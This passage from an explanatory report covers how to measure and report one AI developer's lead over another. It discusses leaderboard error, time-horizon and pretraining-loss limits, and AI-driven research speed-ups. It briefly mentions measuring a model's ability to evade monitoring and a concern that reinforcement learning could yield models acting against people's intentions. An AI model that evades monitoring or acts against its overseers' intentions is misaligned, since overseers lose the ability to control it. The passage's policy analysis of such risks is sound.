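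A lead in months can also mean two different things. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower, 3 points behind, gains 16. The follower will reach the leader's present level in about 2.3 months, but will take 18 months to catch up if the leader keeps improving. A company considering a pause needs the shorter figure, because its own models would stop improving while its rivals' models continued to improve.

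A lag can also be measured without choosing a trend, by looking up when the leaders first reached the follower's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's September file, scored 157.33 and came out on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to score at least that much, on 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 months behind. The two ends of K3's 90% interval give lags of 2.8 and 7.1 months. One unusually early release can change the result by months, and the method tends to overstate the lag because the winner's curse makes leaders' scores a little too high.

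### A procedure for reporting a lead

The following steps deal with the main sources of error in a claim that one developer leads another:

1. Before looking at any scores, write down the leaderboard and its version, the date or period, and whether the comparison is between models, developers or countries. Also write down the smallest lead that would change the decision.
2. Count the models that each side entered, including private variants if anyone has disclosed them. A fairer comparison uses one model per side, named in advance.
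3. Report the gap with its confidence interval, calculated from task-by-task results if they are available.
4. Name the leading group, the models that the data cannot rule out as the best.
5. Test the leader and its closest rivals again on new tasks or new votes, and report the gap from the new data alone.
6. Convert the gap to months only at the end, and state which trend the conversion uses.

Epoch AI's file of 1 September 2026 provides an example. The example compares developers' best models and treats a lead of three months, or 3.5 points, as the smallest that matters. The file includes 11 OpenAI models and 7 Anthropic models released in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to 4.5 if the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. At the recent rate of improvement, Anthropic's lead is about three weeks, with an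 interval from 2.5 months behind to 3.8 months ahead. These data therefore can't rule out a tie or a three-month lead.

At least four models belong in the leading group, two from each company. Whether Kimi K3 also belongs depends on the correlation between its error and Fable 5's. It trails Fable 5 by 5.2 points, which is 2.9 standard errors if the correlation is 0.5 and 2.1 if the errors are uncorrelated. With nine close competitors, the cutoff for ruling a model out as the best is about 2.4 standard errors. A claim that only American developers could be first would therefore depend on a correlation that the file doesn't include.

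The date is an essential part of such a statement, since OpenAI was back in first place within days.

New tasks are often hard to get. An alternative is to split the existing tasks at random, as Xu and colleagues did to check their correction, and use one half to find the leader and the other half to measure its lead. The measurement is then less precise because it uses fewer tasks. In the earlier example of two models whose scores were 4 points apart on 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap would rise from 1.9 points to 2.6.

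### How many tasks a reliable top score needs

Whoever designs a test can also limit the winner's curse beforehand. If several models are tied for the lead, the expected inflation of the top score falls with the square root of the number of tasks, N:

```
inflation = δ / √N        so        N ≥ (δ / ε)²
```

Here ε is the largest inflation that the designer will accept. The constant δ depends on how many models are close to the top, how correlated their errors are and how much the result varies from task to task. It is simplest to estimate δ from an existing leaderboard, by multiplying the measured inflation by √N. The corrections that Xu and colleagues calculated give similar values for four quite different tests:

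| Benchmark | Tasks now | Estimated inflation, in points | δ, in points | Tasks needed for 1 point | Tasks needed for half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.12 | 25 | 630 | 2,500 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 1.5 | 26 | 680 | 2,700 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 3.86 | 27 | 740 | 3,000 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 3.1 | 22 | 480 | 1,900 |

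A 50-task test is far too small to support a decision that depends on a lead of 1 or 2 points, and even with 500 tasks, an inflation of about a point remains.

The rule overestimates the number of tasks needed if one model is really ahead, and underestimates it if more equally good models join the board later, because that increases δ.

### Limits that don't depend on rank

A developer or regulator can avoid judging who leads by setting a limit on capability itself. Every developer whose model crosses the limit must then add safeguards or stop, whatever its rivals are doing. But such a limit requires a reliable way to measure capability, and each of the main candidate scales has problems.

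One candidate measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons have doubled about every four months. A rule could require stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above, say, one month of human work.

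Errors in the human times would shift the date on which a model crosses that line. ErnestScribbler (2026), a blogger, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. An error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months if horizons double every four months. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, or about one and a half to two months at the same rate.

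Such an error affects every model's horizon in much the same way, so it mostly cancels out in a comparison between two models, but not in a comparison between a model and a fixed limit. Absolute limits therefore remove the uncertainty about rivals but are more exposed to errors in the scale.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refitted the horizons using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

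The newest models are the hardest to place on this scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement than on coding. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A limit based on tasks that a computer can check could therefore overstate how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

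Applying a limit also requires a measurement at the right time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has limited capacity, so it may measure a new model only some time after its release, or not at all.

### Loss and the pace of research

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another scale in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Researchers often report this as perplexity:

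```
perplexity = e^loss
```

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded a few weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants.

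OpenAI's models show how much this leaves out. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives the scores that Kaplan cites from Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Epoch AI's public index gives a similar result, with 137.6 for GPT-4.5 and 147.1 for o3. Their 90% intervals are almost 6 points apart, so the difference is too large to be chance.

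A developer could also get around the limit. Kaplan argues that changes to training could make the loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly. They still think the proposal would help, though less than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan also worries that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

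Loss is no use for ranking developers either. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that, according to Kaplan, OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A shared limit on loss would require the companies to use the same test text and divide it into pieces the same way. Otherwise, each would have to set a limit on its own scale.

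Kaplan would add three measures to loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's own threshold already uses the third. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of progress. If computing power and algorithms would normally each improve threefold in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain, a doubled pace would mean about an 81-fold gain in that year.

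Whether the pace has doubled is as hard to settle as a close race for first place. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the figures in Anthropic's unredacted August risk report. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR later found a range from 1.3 to 3 plausible, which runs from a modest speed-up to one well past the threshold. The evidence also arrives late, because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic can therefore meet the threshold based on its own forecasts, but outsiders can't check the ones it doesn't publish.

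Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that a company could report without reference to its rivals: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

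For now, each company would calculate these figures about itself. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic's risk reports for the same reason, because the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor its figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.
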